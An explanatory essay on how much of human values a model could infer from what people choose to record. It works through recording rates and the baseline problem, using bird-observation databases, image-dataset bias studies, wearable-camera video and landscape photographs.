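# How much of human values a model can infer from what people choose to record

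## How the choice to record something can carry information

People record very little of what they come across. A walker passes hundreds of birds and photographs a few, a diarist writes down two or three events from a day, and a doctor orders some of the many tests a patient could have. These are all records, in the broad sense of anything a person chose to make or keep. People didn't make them to teach a computer what matters in life, but their choices follow patterns. A system that learns from large amounts of data, such as a language model, might use those patterns to infer some of what people care about. The question is how much it could learn this way, apart from what people say when asked.

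*Intent Lenses* (Ram, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to infer why a researcher took each of their photographs at an academic conference, such as to keep a summary or follow up a reference. Most of the photographs were of slides. Nine researchers used the system on their own photographs without explaining anything to the model beforehand, and eight reported that it had inferred their intentions accurately. The sample was small, and the study did not compare the system with any other.

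### What people say when asked

Developers can already find out what people want by asking for their preferences. The responses, called explicit feedback, include star ratings, survey answers, and choices between two answers from a chatbot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for shaping a language model's behavior, uses choices between chatbot answers. As Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) explain in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, paid workers compare possible outputs, a second model learns from the comparisons to score any output, and the developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score well.

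Usually only a few people do the comparing. Klingefjord and colleagues describe a small group of contractors who follow instructions from an even smaller group of company employees. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that only 29 gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100.

People also leave out some of their preferences when asked about them. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford University, said in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) that anyone on the street, if asked what an autonomous car should do, would say "collision avoidance", although people have many other preferences about how a car drives. Longer questionnaires do not fully solve this problem. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation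 in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) cites critics who find the standard values questionnaires incomplete and insensitive to context, and offers studying people's behavior and choices as an alternative.

Some preferences may be impossible to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts by looking at which texts editors, juries and voters had picked, rather than by asking raters. They trained one model on the texts themselves and another only on scores for criteria that a person could state in words or a program could check. These criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. The researchers tested several other explanations for the gap and do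 not claim that it consists of tacit knowledge. The gap still gives developers a reason to study people's choices as well as their answers.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) infers preferences from text people had already written, because explicit preference data is expensive and hard to scale. The system generates a question that a given text answers, has a model produce several answers, and scores them using the original text as a reference. The best and worst answers become a training pair. On a standard test, a model trained this way beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 36% of the time, compared with 27% for the same model trained by the same method on conventional preference data. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, so the gain reflects a model's ratings rather than people's. The method doesn't account for what the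 writers left out.

In the slides for his talk *AI: The Story So Far*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the general case that human behavior is the best source of information about human values, and that there is a vast amount of evidence about it. Recording something is one kind of behavior, and so is arranging one's room. However, *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences* (2024) notes that learning from behavior saves users effort but gives them no control over what the system infers, and that most users prefer a mixture of implicit learning and explicit controls.

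### The recording rate

To learn anything from what people chose to record, one has to know what they could have recorded. Call this the baseline: everything that was there to be recorded, whether or not anyone recorded it. The recording rate of a kind of thing is the share of it in the baseline that ended up in the record. The share of that kind in the record is then proportional to its share in the baseline times its recording rate. In symbols, if p(x) is the share of kind x in the baseline and w(x) its recording rate, its share in the record is

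r(x) = p(x) × w(x) / W

where W is the average recording rate over the whole baseline. The statistician C. R. Rao gives this relation in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment* (1984) and traces the idea to work by R. A. Fisher in 1934.

Suppose that some people see 900 crows and 100 owls, and come home with 9 photographs of crows and 10 of owls.

| | Seen | Share of baseline | Photographed | Share of record | Recording rate |
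|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crows | 900 | 90% | 9 | 47% | 1% |
| Owls | 100 | 10% | 10 | 53% | 10% |

These people photographed one owl in ten and one crow in a hundred, but the photographs are split almost evenly between the two. Someone who had only the photographs might conclude that these people find crows and owls about equally worth a picture. In the formula, the owls' share of the birds (10%) is multiplied by the rate at which people photographed them (10%) and divided by the average recording rate (19 in 1,000, or 1.9%). The result is 53%, which matches the owls' share of the photographs.

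The inference depends entirely on the baseline. If the same people had seen 500 crows and 500 owls, the same 19 photographs would mean nearly equal recording rates of 1.8% and 2%. In the original example, dividing each bird's share of the record by its share of the baseline gives about 0.53 for crows and 5.3 for owls, so we can calculate the tenfold ratio without knowing the total number of birds. The selection pattern consists of such differences in recording rate between kinds of things.

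Ecologists use the same arithmetic to work out which habitats an animal prefers. Florko, Togunov and colleagues (2024) explain in *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* that an animal's use of a habitat depends on how available the habitat is and how strongly the animal selects it, so dividing use by availability gives the strength of selection. In practice, researchers treat the animal's tracked positions as the used places and random points from its home range as the available ones.

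Deciding what counts as available is difficult. One common model treats the animal's whole home range as available, while another counts only the places it could reach from its last position. Florko and colleagues fitted both, and a third model of a different type, to the track of a single ringed seal, and each identified different areas as important. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) calls availability a modeling choice and cites work showing that the same coefficient can mean different things under different definitions of availability.

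The owl example has the same difficulty. Suppose the walkers also passed 300 sleeping owls without noticing them. Including those owls in the baseline lowers the recording rate to 2.5% and shrinks the gap between owls and crows from tenfold to 2.5-fold. Both rates are correct, but the one based on sightings measures how often people record an owl they have seen, while the one based on all owls present also depends on whether people see them.

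### What a recording rate mixes together

Recording rates depend on how much effort recording takes as well as on interest, so the tenfold difference doesn't directly measure how much more people like owls. One of four doctoral students whom Ram and colleagues interviewed said that when a talk was closely related to their work, "the number of photos goes up accordingly". Another student photographed slides because it was quicker than typing, and had seen people photograph almost an entire presentation. When people do that, a photo of any one slide is little evidence of their interest in it.

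Novelty also affects what people record. A family photographs the first snow of the winter but not the tenth, even though they still like snow just as much. People also leave out what their audience already knows. A hotel guest's review mentions the noisy elevator but not that the room had a bed, though the bed mattered far more to the stay. Tan and colleagues rely on the related observation that much of what people post online answers questions readers are likely to have.

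How often people record something also depends on their beliefs, which may be wrong. The students took conference photographs because they expected to go back to them, but they rarely did. The photographs were evidence of what the students thought they would need.

What people record also depends on whether they own the means to record and can use them. In *Understanding Nature Engagement Experiences of Blind People* (2026), participants describe photography as an important way to remember and to express themselves. Yet one asks how they can take a photograph if they cannot see, and another needs guidance on how to hold the phone. A collection of nature photographs will contain few by blind people, and a model that inferred a lack of interest from this would be wrong.

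Some selection happens without anyone choosing. Rao discusses skulls from ancient graves, whose capacity researchers could measure only if they were unbroken. To check whether the unbroken skulls were typical, statisticians used them to work out how capacity relates to length, breadth and height, then estimated the capacity of the broken skulls from whatever dimensions survived. In at least two collections, the unbroken skulls were smaller on average than the broken ones, which is evidence that small skulls survive burial better. The formula applies to the skulls as it does to the owls, but here the rate reflects how bone breaks rather than anyone's interest in small skulls.

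Very different combinations of these causes can produce identical records. Suppose people want to photograph one in eight of the owls they see and one in eight of the crows. Owls sit still, so 80% of attempts succeed, while crows fly off and only 8% succeed. The recording rates are then 10% for owls and 1% for crows, the same as before, even though people are equally interested in both. Economists would call this an identification problem, meaning that a quantity can't be worked out from a given kind of data, even with unlimited amounts of it. A million more photographs and sightings would make the estimates of the two recording rates very precise, but wouldn't show how much of the difference comes from people wanting to take a picture and how much from the ease of taking one.

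### Attention and value

Even if one could remove the effects of ease, novelty and the other factors, leaving only interest, the recording rate would still measure attention, meaning what people notice and record. Value is what they would, on reflection, want protected or promoted. The two often go together, but people also photograph burst pipes and dented cars, and they do not want more of either. A high recording rate therefore does not show whether people want more or less of what they record.

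Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared attention with stated wishes in 20 young American social media users. Each had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They reacted to posts from unreliable sources about as much as to posts from reliable ones, but gave the reliable ones significantly more coins. The researchers had excluded people who showed no such gap, so the study can't be used to estimate how common it is, but it does show what the gap is like for those who have it. One participant, for example, had liked a single conspiracy theory post and then received a large number of them that they didn't want.

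Coins handed out in a survey are not quite values either, since people can answer hastily. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) sets a more demanding standard, considered preferences, which are what people would choose if they had adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. It adds that values concerning society as a whole rarely appear as separate choices that a system could observe. For example, someone may care a great deal about fair courts but never have occasion to record anything about them.

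Klingefjord and colleagues cite Iason Gabriel's definition of values as facts about what is good or bad and what should be promoted. They find this too vague to apply and prefer Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend checks that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the wish for intimacy expresses a value. The booking would look the same whichever criterion mattered, so an observer who sees only the booking has to guess.

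Most research on aligning AI with human values does not define those values. Of the 94 papers Smart and colleagues reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no specific group of people whose values they meant. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a separate review of 172 articles, also finds that researchers often use "value alignment" imprecisely.

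The exact percentages deserve some caution. Smart and colleagues sampled papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cited four well-known works, most of them on training models with human feedback, so we would expect the papers to rely heavily on preferences. Their readers also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is not much better than chance when most answers are "no". But 79% is a large majority, and the readers would have to have misread many papers for the true figure to be below half.

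## Birds people see and birds they photograph

Birdwatchers' records let us do the owl and crow calculation with real birds. On eBird, a database from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, users submit checklists from their outings and state whether each is complete, meaning it includes every species they could identify. On iNaturalist, an app that covers all wildlife, users upload whatever they like, almost always with a photograph. *Identifying engaging bird species and traits with community science observations* (Stoudt, Goldstein and de Valpine, 2022) used complete eBird checklists as a baseline for iNaturalist records from the 48 contiguous US states through 2019.

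### Three filters and an index

A bird has to pass three filters to end up on iNaturalist. The presence filter is whether the species is in the area, and the detectability filter is whether a skilled observer could see or hear it. The engagement filter is whether the user notices the bird, manages to photograph it, and thinks it worth uploading. A complete checklist involves only presence and detectability, so Stoudt and colleagues attribute the remaining differences between the two databases to engagement.

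They measured engagement with an overreporting index, which is a difference in log odds. If r is a species' share of the bird records on iNaturalist and p is its share on eBird, then

index = ln[r / (1 − r)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]

An index of ln 2, or about 0.69, means that the odds of a new record being that species are twice as high on iNaturalist as on eBird. In the earlier example, the odds of a bird being an owl were 10 to 90 among the sightings and 10 to 9 among the photographs. The second odds are ten times as high, so the owls' index is ln 10, or about 2.3, which matches the tenfold difference in recording rates. With hundreds of species, the index compares each one's recording rate with the average for all the others. An index of zero therefore means that people record a species about as readily as other birds, and if some species are above zero, others must be below it.

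The two groups of users also go birdwatching in different places. If iNaturalist simply had more users in California, Californian birds would look popular. To avoid this, Stoudt and colleagues divided the country into hexagons measuring 20 km from center to corner, estimated each species' share of each database within each hexagon, and took the median difference. They counted a species once per checklist however many individuals the user saw, so the baseline measures how often users encountered a species.

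Of 472 bird species, 52 were significantly overreported on iNaturalist compared with eBird, and 158 were significantly underreported. The most overreported included the wild turkey, burrowing owl, bald eagle and Indian peafowl, with odds roughly 1.6 to 45 times those on eBird. The most underreported included the American crow, chimney swift and several shorebirds, with odds between 0.002 and 0.13 times those on eBird.

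Stoudt and colleagues then tested whether a bird's traits predicted its index, using the 424 species with reliable estimates. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait, with the other traits held constant.

| Trait | Effect on index | 95% interval | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass (log) | 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.47 | +36% |
| Color contrast | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.19 | +13% |
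| Range size (log) | −0.13 | −0.25 to −0.03 | −12% |
| Share of checklists with the species (log) | −0.08 | −0.19 to 0.03 | −8%, not significant |

People recorded large, colorful birds with small ranges more often than encounter rates would predict. These effects are small compared with the differences between individual species. The analysis also left out 49 species with extreme and unreliable indexes, and including them changed the results meaningfully.

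### Charisma or convenience

The index could reflect charisma, which is conservationists' term for wide public appeal, or the fact that large birds are easier to photograph. Stoudt and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, but they see the crow as a hint that convenience isn't the only one. Crows are large, common and fairly bold, yet people rarely upload them.

The crow is weaker evidence than it looks. *Large-bodied birds are over-represented in unstructured citizen science data* (Callaghan, Poore and colleagues, 2021) compares the same two platforms and lists the crow among the birds that people identify largely by ear. An eBird user who hears a crow behind some trees adds it to the checklist, but an iNaturalist user usually needs a picture. In New York State, the most overrepresented birds included the house sparrow and the American robin, both familiar birds that are easy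 to see and photograph.

Callaghan and colleagues instead predicted the number of iNaturalist records of each species in each state from the number of eBird records, then looked at which species had more than predicted. Across species, the eBird counts, which reflect how often people encounter a bird, explained about 90% of the variation in the iNaturalist counts. Any sign of people's preferences has to come from the remaining 10% or so.

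Callaghan and colleagues also found that large birds were overrepresented, which they attribute mainly to convenience, since a phone can take a usable picture of a heron but a warbler may need a long lens. Birds that gather in large flocks were overrepresented too, perhaps because a flock offers more chances for a photograph. Color had no detectable effect. However, Callaghan and colleagues measured how bright a bird is and how far its color is from brown, whereas Stoudt and colleagues measured contrast, so the evidence that people prefer to record colorful birds depends on how one defines colorful.

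The two studies also seem to disagree about rarity. Callaghan and colleagues found moderate evidence that species at low risk of extinction, their stand-in for common species, were overrepresented. However, their method would miss a general tendency to neglect common birds, because the prediction from eBird counts would already include it. Extinction risk is also a crude measure of how often an American birdwatcher encounters a species.

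The rules of the two platforms also affect the index. Some eBird users leave out captive birds because they believe these don't count, which may explain part of the peafowl's high score. Both studies used only iNaturalist records whose species other users had confirmed. A blurry photograph of a small brown shorebird may not be confirmed, so some birds could look underreported even though people had photographed and uploaded them.

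Many iNaturalist users are also trying to extend a personal list of species. Suppose someone photographs each species once, and meets crows 200 times and burrowing owls twice. Their recording rate is 0.5% for crows and 50% for the owls, even if they like both equally. Bowler, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making of citizen scientists when recording species observations*, found similar behavior in a survey of 899 people in Germany who record wildlife. More than half said they were often or very often prompted to report a chance sighting because the species was rare. Only 25% were likely to report a species again if they had seen it in the same place within the past week, and 44% if they had last seen it within the past year. List-keeping is unlikely to be the main cause of the American pattern, though. If it were, species on many checklists should be strongly underreported,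 but that effect was small and not statistically significant.

Later studies of other animals have found similar patterns that are hard to explain for the same reason. *Logistical and preference bias in participatory science butterfly data* (Goldstein, Stoudt and colleagues, 2024) reports that 53 of 194 butterfly species were overreported and 34 underreported, and that species that were easy to identify tended to be overreported. Large, brightly colored orb-weaving spiders also attract more iNaturalist reports than small, dull ones. Publicity probably increases reports too, as with the Jorō spider, an arrival from Asia that the American press covered heavily in 2022.

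Forti and Szabo (2025), in *Global community science data on mammals underreport small and diurnal species*, analyzed 1.9 million iNaturalist records of 3,643 mammal species. Large and wide-ranging species had more records, but the study had no baseline like eBird's checklists. *iNaturalist and Structured Mammal Surveys Reflect Similar Species Richness* compares iNaturalist records with surveys that follow a fixed method. The comparison excluded land mammals too small for automatic cameras to document reliably, but the two sources still differed substantially in which species they contained. The difficulty of documenting very small animals therefore can't be the only cause, although the study cites practical obstacles as well as preference.

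Misidentification can also inflate a species' record count and make it seem more popular than it is. *Citizen science data as a tool for monitoring moss diversity in Poland* attributes the many records of one familiar moss, *Hypnum cupressiforme*, largely to people and identification software mistaking similar-looking species for it.

### Asking the people who record

Researchers can also separate interest from convenience by asking people directly. *A local community on a global collective intelligence platform* (Arazy, Kaplan-Mintz and colleagues, 2024) studied a group of iNaturalist users in northern Israel over four years, focusing on 27 core members who had contributed 82% of the project's records. Members most often mentioned whether something could be recorded at all, which came up in 36% of their remarks. Its value to the community came next, followed by personal preference and then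 convenience. These answers suggest that personal preference is far from the main thing such records measure, though people may not know or admit all their reasons, and this was one close-knit group.

People rating photographs don't have to find or photograph the birds themselves, so their ratings offer a further test. In *What drives our aesthetic attraction to birds?*, Santangeli, Haukka and colleagues (2023) used more than 400,000 scores from over 6,000 people, who rated the appearance of birds from 1 to 10. People preferred vivid colors, especially blue and red, as well as long crests and tails. They also preferred smaller birds and birds with large ranges, the opposite of what Stoudt and colleagues found on iNaturalist.

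If the index measured how beautiful people find birds, size should have had the opposite effect. The ratings don't rule out charisma in a wider sense, since a turkey can be impressive without being pretty. Photographs also give little idea of a bird's size, and the raters judged species from all over the world. Still, only the preference for color appears in both studies, and Callaghan and colleagues did not find it in the iNaturalist records.

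Preferences also vary with experience. In *Charismatic species and birdwatching*, Randler, Staller and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,303 German birdwatchers and found that advanced birdwatchers preferred smaller, duller and harder-to-find birds than casual and intermediate ones did. Similarly, van Tongeren and Sistri (2023) found in iNaturalist records of Italian butterflies that a species' size had less influence on what more engaged users recorded. A change in the mix of users could therefore change which species get recorded, even if no individual's tastes change.

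This matters for the baseline too, because eBird probably attracts keener birdwatchers than iNaturalist does. eBird users can't leave dull birds off a complete checklist, but they still choose where to go. According to *The influence of rare birds on observer effort and subsequent rarity discovery*, growing numbers of American eBird users travel to see rare birds soon after someone reports one. Their checklists then contain more rarities than an ordinary walk would produce, which makes iNaturalist users look less drawn to rare birds than they are.

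### Birds people look up

People don't need a camera to look up a bird, and they can look up birds they have never encountered. Mittermeier, Roll and colleagues, in *Birds that are more commonly encountered in the wild*, analyzed 367 million views of Wikipedia pages about more than 10,000 bird species in 25 languages. They paired each language with the country or region where most of its readers live, and used eBird to estimate how often people there encounter each species. In 24 of the 25 languages, encounters predicted page views better than body size did. In German, encounters accounted for 52% of the variation in views and body size for 6%. Correia, Jepson and colleagues (2016), in *Familiarity breeds content*, similarly found that for four groups of Brazilian birds, a species' online visibility within Brazil depended mostly on how many people lived within its range.

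This appears to conflict with the iNaturalist results, in which people favored large birds with small ranges. Most of the conflict arises because Mittermeier and colleagues counted total views, whereas the overreporting index compares records with encounters. Total iNaturalist records also rise with encounters, as the 90% figure from Callaghan and colleagues shows.

On German Wikipedia, page views rose with roughly the square root of the odds that a checklist included the bird. A tenfold increase in those odds went with about 3.2 times as many views, so for most birds the number of views per encounter fell by about two thirds. The relationship was at least this weak in nearly every other language, and in all of them views rose more slowly than encounters. Common birds therefore get more attention in total but less per encounter. Part of this pattern may be an artifact, because a rough measure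 of encounters makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Schuetz and Johnston, in *Characterizing the cultural niches of North American birds*, separate total attention from attention per encounter by comparing Google searches for 621 species with how often people encounter them.

Larger birds also got more page views in 21 of the 25 languages. Where the effect of size differed between birds from the readers' region and birds from elsewhere, it was nearly always stronger for those from elsewhere, which readers are unlikely to have seen near home. Ease of photography can't explain these page views, so some of the overreporting of large birds on iNaturalist probably reflects interest. Zoos and the media may have created some of that interest. The dodo, which went extinct before photography was invented, had the most-viewed bird page in both French and Portuguese.

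Large birds attract more attention online even though people rate smaller ones as more attractive. Mittermeier and colleagues warn that page views don't show whether people like a species, since some readers may consider it a pest. The iNaturalist index also offers little guidance on which birds most need protection, because many of the most endangered species are missing from the analysis. Too few people had recorded them on eBird to provide a baseline.

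## What photographers point their cameras at

The bird comparison was possible because eBird users list the species they come across, whether or not they photograph them. Nobody keeps such a list for the rest of what people see, so computer vision researchers have instead compared large collections of photographs with each other. If a computer can tell which of two collections a photograph came from, at least one of them is not an even sample of what people see.

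### Guessing which collection a photograph came from

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to tell which of 12 image collections a picture came from, a game they called "Name That Dataset". Researchers were using these collections to train object recognition, and the classifier learned from 1,000 images from each. On new images, the best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

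The classifier could tell the collections apart partly because some consisted of street scenes and others of single objects. So Torralba and Efros cut out only the cars from five of the collections and repeated the test. The classifier still named the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car. Such differences affect what a model learns from the images. On average, models trained to recognize pictures containing cars scored 53.4 on new images from their own collection and 27.5 on images from the others.

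Researchers responded by building larger and more varied collections, but these turned out to be easy to tell apart too. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a neural network on a million images each from YFCC (100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the web), and DataComp (about a billion captioned images from a general crawl of the web). The network correctly identified the collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With six collections, accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 17% for guessing. Across all 20 ways of choosing three of the six, the lowest accuracy was 62.8%.

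As a control, they drew three random sets of images from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. The network did no better than chance on new images, so the collections must really differ. People find the differences hard to see, though. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labeled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% on the three-way test.

### What gives a collection away

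To find out what the network was using, Zeng, Yin and Liu removed most of the information from the images and trained a new model on what was left (*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, 2024).

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| A map labeling each region, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption written by another model | 63.8% |
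| Boxes with the names of the objects | 61.9% |
| The average color of the image | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

The captions are the most informative result, because a caption such as "a mug on a white background" contains little except the subject of the picture. YFCC had more streets, landscapes and groups of people doing things, while DataComp had more products, logos and plain backgrounds. CC fell in between, with many rooms and social events.

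But the full 82 to 85% is a poor measure of such differences. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, noticed that the three collections contain images of different sizes. Networks usually need all their images to be the same size, and resizing leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. When the researchers gave trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures, the networks assigned 75 to 83% of those that were 100 pixels wide to DataComp, where images of that size are common. Networks trained only on the distortions that resizing produces reached 88 to 89% accuracy, higher than networks trained on the images themselves. Liu and He had tried to rule out technical explanations by blurring the images and adding noise, but this doesn't remove the traces of resizing.

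Medical images have the same problem. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) calls it well documented that models can identify which institution an image came from by traces of how it was made, rather than by anything medically relevant. Such traces can come from differences between hospitals' scanners, which don't reflect anyone's interests.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure content alone. They used a model that represents images mainly by what they show, and sorted the images into three groups by similarity, without using information about their source. They then matched the groups to the three collections as favorably as possible, and only 47% of the images were in the right group. They conclude that the collections differ in content far less than earlier work suggested.

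That conclusion goes too far for inferring what people choose to record. Even when recording rates differ greatly, it is only moderately easy to tell which collection a single image came from. In the owl and crow example, owls are recorded at ten times the rate of crows, so they make up 10% of the sightings and 53% of the photographs. Someone guessing which set a bird came from does best by answering "photographs" for every owl and "sightings" for every crow. With equal numbers from each set, this strategy is right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The three groups that the computer forms also may not match the differences between the collections. The photographs could therefore differ greatly in what they show even though the accuracy was 47%, and the 64% that Zeng and colleagues obtained from captions suggests that they do.

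### Photographer, platform or curator

YFCC has more street scenes than DataComp, but we can't tell from this who prefers street scenes. A photograph reaches a collection only after someone takes it, someone puts it online and a curator keeps it. This is another identification problem, because the share of street scenes in the collection falls by the same amount whether photographers take half as many or a curator discards half of them.

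Zeng and colleagues trace several of the differences to the platform and the curators. Flickr users often upload personal photographs and landscapes, and the makers of YFCC did little filtering, which probably explains the dataset's outdoor scenes. The makers of DataComp kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, which tend to show a single object. They also kept images that a model scored as matching their captions well, which favors pictures containing text. A system that used DataComp to infer what people like to photograph would partly be learning what the curators selected for.

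Platforms' rules also affect which photographs get shared. *Spatial Covariance between Aesthetic Value & Other Ecosystem Services* reports that Panoramio, a site for sharing photographs of places, excluded images whose main subject was people, machines or the inside of a building. Someone who counted the site's photographs might wrongly conclude that people value landscapes more than their families.

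Even the photographer's influence is hard to isolate. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) uses the term "capture bias" for differences in how people take pictures, which covers both the camera and the collector's preferences for certain viewpoints and lighting. Caltech-101's makers found images through Google and cleaned the results by hand, so the many side views of cars could reflect how people photograph cars, which photographs Google ranked highly, or which ones the person cleaning the results thought were good examples.

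The contents of a collection are also hard to interpret without a baseline. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports that a classifier labeled around 44 million of the roughly 100 million items in YFCC as outdoor and around 11 million as related to people. Most people spend more of their day indoors than outdoors, so they probably photograph outdoor scenes at a higher rate. But better light and travel could explain this as well as a preference for the outdoors could, and nobody knows how many indoor and outdoor scenes the photographers passed. Torralba and Efros wrote in 2011 that measuring a collection's bias correctly would mean comparing it with the real visual world, which would itself have to be represented by a dataset that could be biased too.

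### Video as a baseline

A camera that someone wears all day and never switches off comes close to providing the missing baseline, since it films what the wearer faces whether or not it is worth a picture. Xiong and Grauman (2014), in *Detecting Snap Points in Egocentric Video with a Web Photo Prior*, looked for the frames in such video that could pass for deliberate photographs. Their method has four steps:

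1. Collect about 130,000 photographs from the web, covering 899 kinds of scene. People took these on purpose, so they serve as examples of what deliberate photographs look like.
2. Describe every photograph and every video frame with numbers for blur, the direction of the main lines, the layout of the scene and its textures. A tilted horizon, for example, suggests that nobody was aiming the camera.
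3. Adjust these descriptions so that the lower quality of a wearable camera doesn't by itself make a frame look unlike a web photograph.
4. For each frame, find the 60 most similar web photographs and add up the similarities.

In symbols, the score of a frame x is

S(x) = K(x, w₁) + K(x, w₂) + … + K(x, w₆₀)

where w₁ to w₆₀ are the 60 nearest web photographs and K measures how similar two images are after the adjustment. A high score means that the frame looks deliberate. The method needs no examples of accidental frames, and nobody has to label anything in advance.

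Xiong and Grauman tested their method on 17.5 hours of video. Four people each wore a camera for three to five hours while eating, working, shopping or driving, and a wheeled robot filmed a campus for 25 minutes. To judge the results, the researchers asked online workers to imagine a camera that sometimes goes off by itself, and to say which of 12,000 frames the owner had taken intentionally. Five workers rated each frame, and by their combined ratings, 14% of the human wearers' frames and 23% of the robot's looked intentional.

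The robot's higher figure is a reason for caution about what the ratings measure. The robot swept its camera from side to side and paused at intervals, without choosing what to photograph, and some of the frames happened to look well composed.

The next table shows how closely the method's ranking of frames agreed with the workers' ratings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column shows the correlation when a computer ranks the frames only by sharpness.

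| Video | Web photographs | Sharpness alone |
|---|---|---|
| First wearer | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Second wearer | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Third wearer | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Fourth wearer | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Robot | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The agreement is moderate, and except in the fourth wearer's video, sharpness alone does nearly as well. Frames apparently look deliberate largely because the camera was still. Xiong and Grauman also report average precision, which is high when intentional-looking frames rank near the top. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.69. The lowest value came from a video in which only 3% of frames looked intentional, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.03. On three of the four wearers' videos, the method slightly outperformed a conventional classifier trained on thousands of labeled frames.

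The choice of web photographs also affected the results. The first wearer spent a lot of time cooking and shopping, with one large object such as a bowl filling the view. Xiong and Grauman suggest that the method did relatively badly for this wearer because the web collection contained few close-ups. A system that learns from one collection what a deliberate photograph looks like will undervalue the kinds of photograph missing from it.

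The method has two further limits for inferring values. Xiong and Grauman designed it to detect composition rather than subject, so it can identify a well-framed view of a parking lot but can't determine whether anyone would want a picture of one. Also, the workers who judged how the frames looked were strangers, and the wearers never said which moments they would have photographed. A direct test would have people wear a continuous camera while taking photographs as usual. Researchers could then divide the number of photographs of each kind of thing by the time it was in view to get recording rates like those for the birds.

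Even then, the baseline would only include what the wearer faced. Su and Grauman (2016), in *Detecting Engagement in Egocentric Video*, note that wearable video makes it easy to tell roughly what someone chose to look at, but not when they were engaged with it. They analyze how the camera moves over longer stretches of time to try to find moments when the wearer pauses to learn more about something. Their method could help separate noticing a thing from choosing to record it.

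### Photographs of places

Many parks and attractions count their visitors, so photographs of places often have a baseline to compare against. *Using social media to quantify nature-based tourism and recreation* (Wood, Guerry and colleagues, 2013) compared Flickr photographs with visitor numbers at 836 attractions around the world. According to Stanford Magazine, the researchers analyzed 1.4 million images tagged with a location, and the visitor numbers came from surveys and headcounts. Places with more visitors had more photographs. The attractions included 108 amusement parks and 37 art galleries, so the result isn't specific to nature.

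One enthusiast can upload hundreds of pictures of a lake, so researchers usually count people rather than pictures. The documentation of InVEST, software that estimates recreation from Flickr data, defines a photo-user-day as one photographer who took at least one photograph at a location on a given day. Ten people who each photograph a lake once therefore count ten times as much as one person who takes ten pictures of it in an afternoon.

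Later checks mostly agree with Wood and colleagues. *Social media reveal ecoregional variation in how weather influences visitor behavior* compares photo-user-days with official summer visits from 2006 to 2018 at 108 US National Park Service sites. It finds a rank correlation of 0.71, which is strong but leaves about half of the variation in the rankings unexplained. *Instagram, Flickr, or Twitter* (Tenkanen, Di Minin and colleagues, 2017) finds that social media activity closely followed the popularity of 56 national parks in Finland and South Africa. *Using social media to quantify spatial and temporal dynamics* (Mancini, Coghill and Lusseau, 2018) compares Flickr data from Scotland with visitor numbers for one national park and a national survey of outdoor recreation, and finds that known patterns in visits helped explain where and when people took photographs.

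Photographs taken near nature don't always show it. *Recreational beneficiaries and their landscape dependencies across national estuary program sites* covers Tillamook Bay in Oregon and Tampa Bay in Florida. When researchers visited, they found more people at places with many Flickr photographs, but many of the pictures showed sports arenas, amusement parks and other built attractions. This was still a problem when they kept only locations on water or wetland.

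van Zanten, Van Berkel and colleagues (2016), in *Continental-scale quantification of landscape values using social media data*, went further and used photographs to measure how much people value landscapes. They gathered about 4.8 million posts from Panoramio, 2.1 million from Instagram and 630,000 from Flickr, and mapped the number of people posting across Europe in squares of 5 by 5 km. The three platforms rarely contradicted each other about which areas had many posts and which had few, with only 6% disagreement. Among landscape features, hills and mountains were the strongest predictors of many posts.

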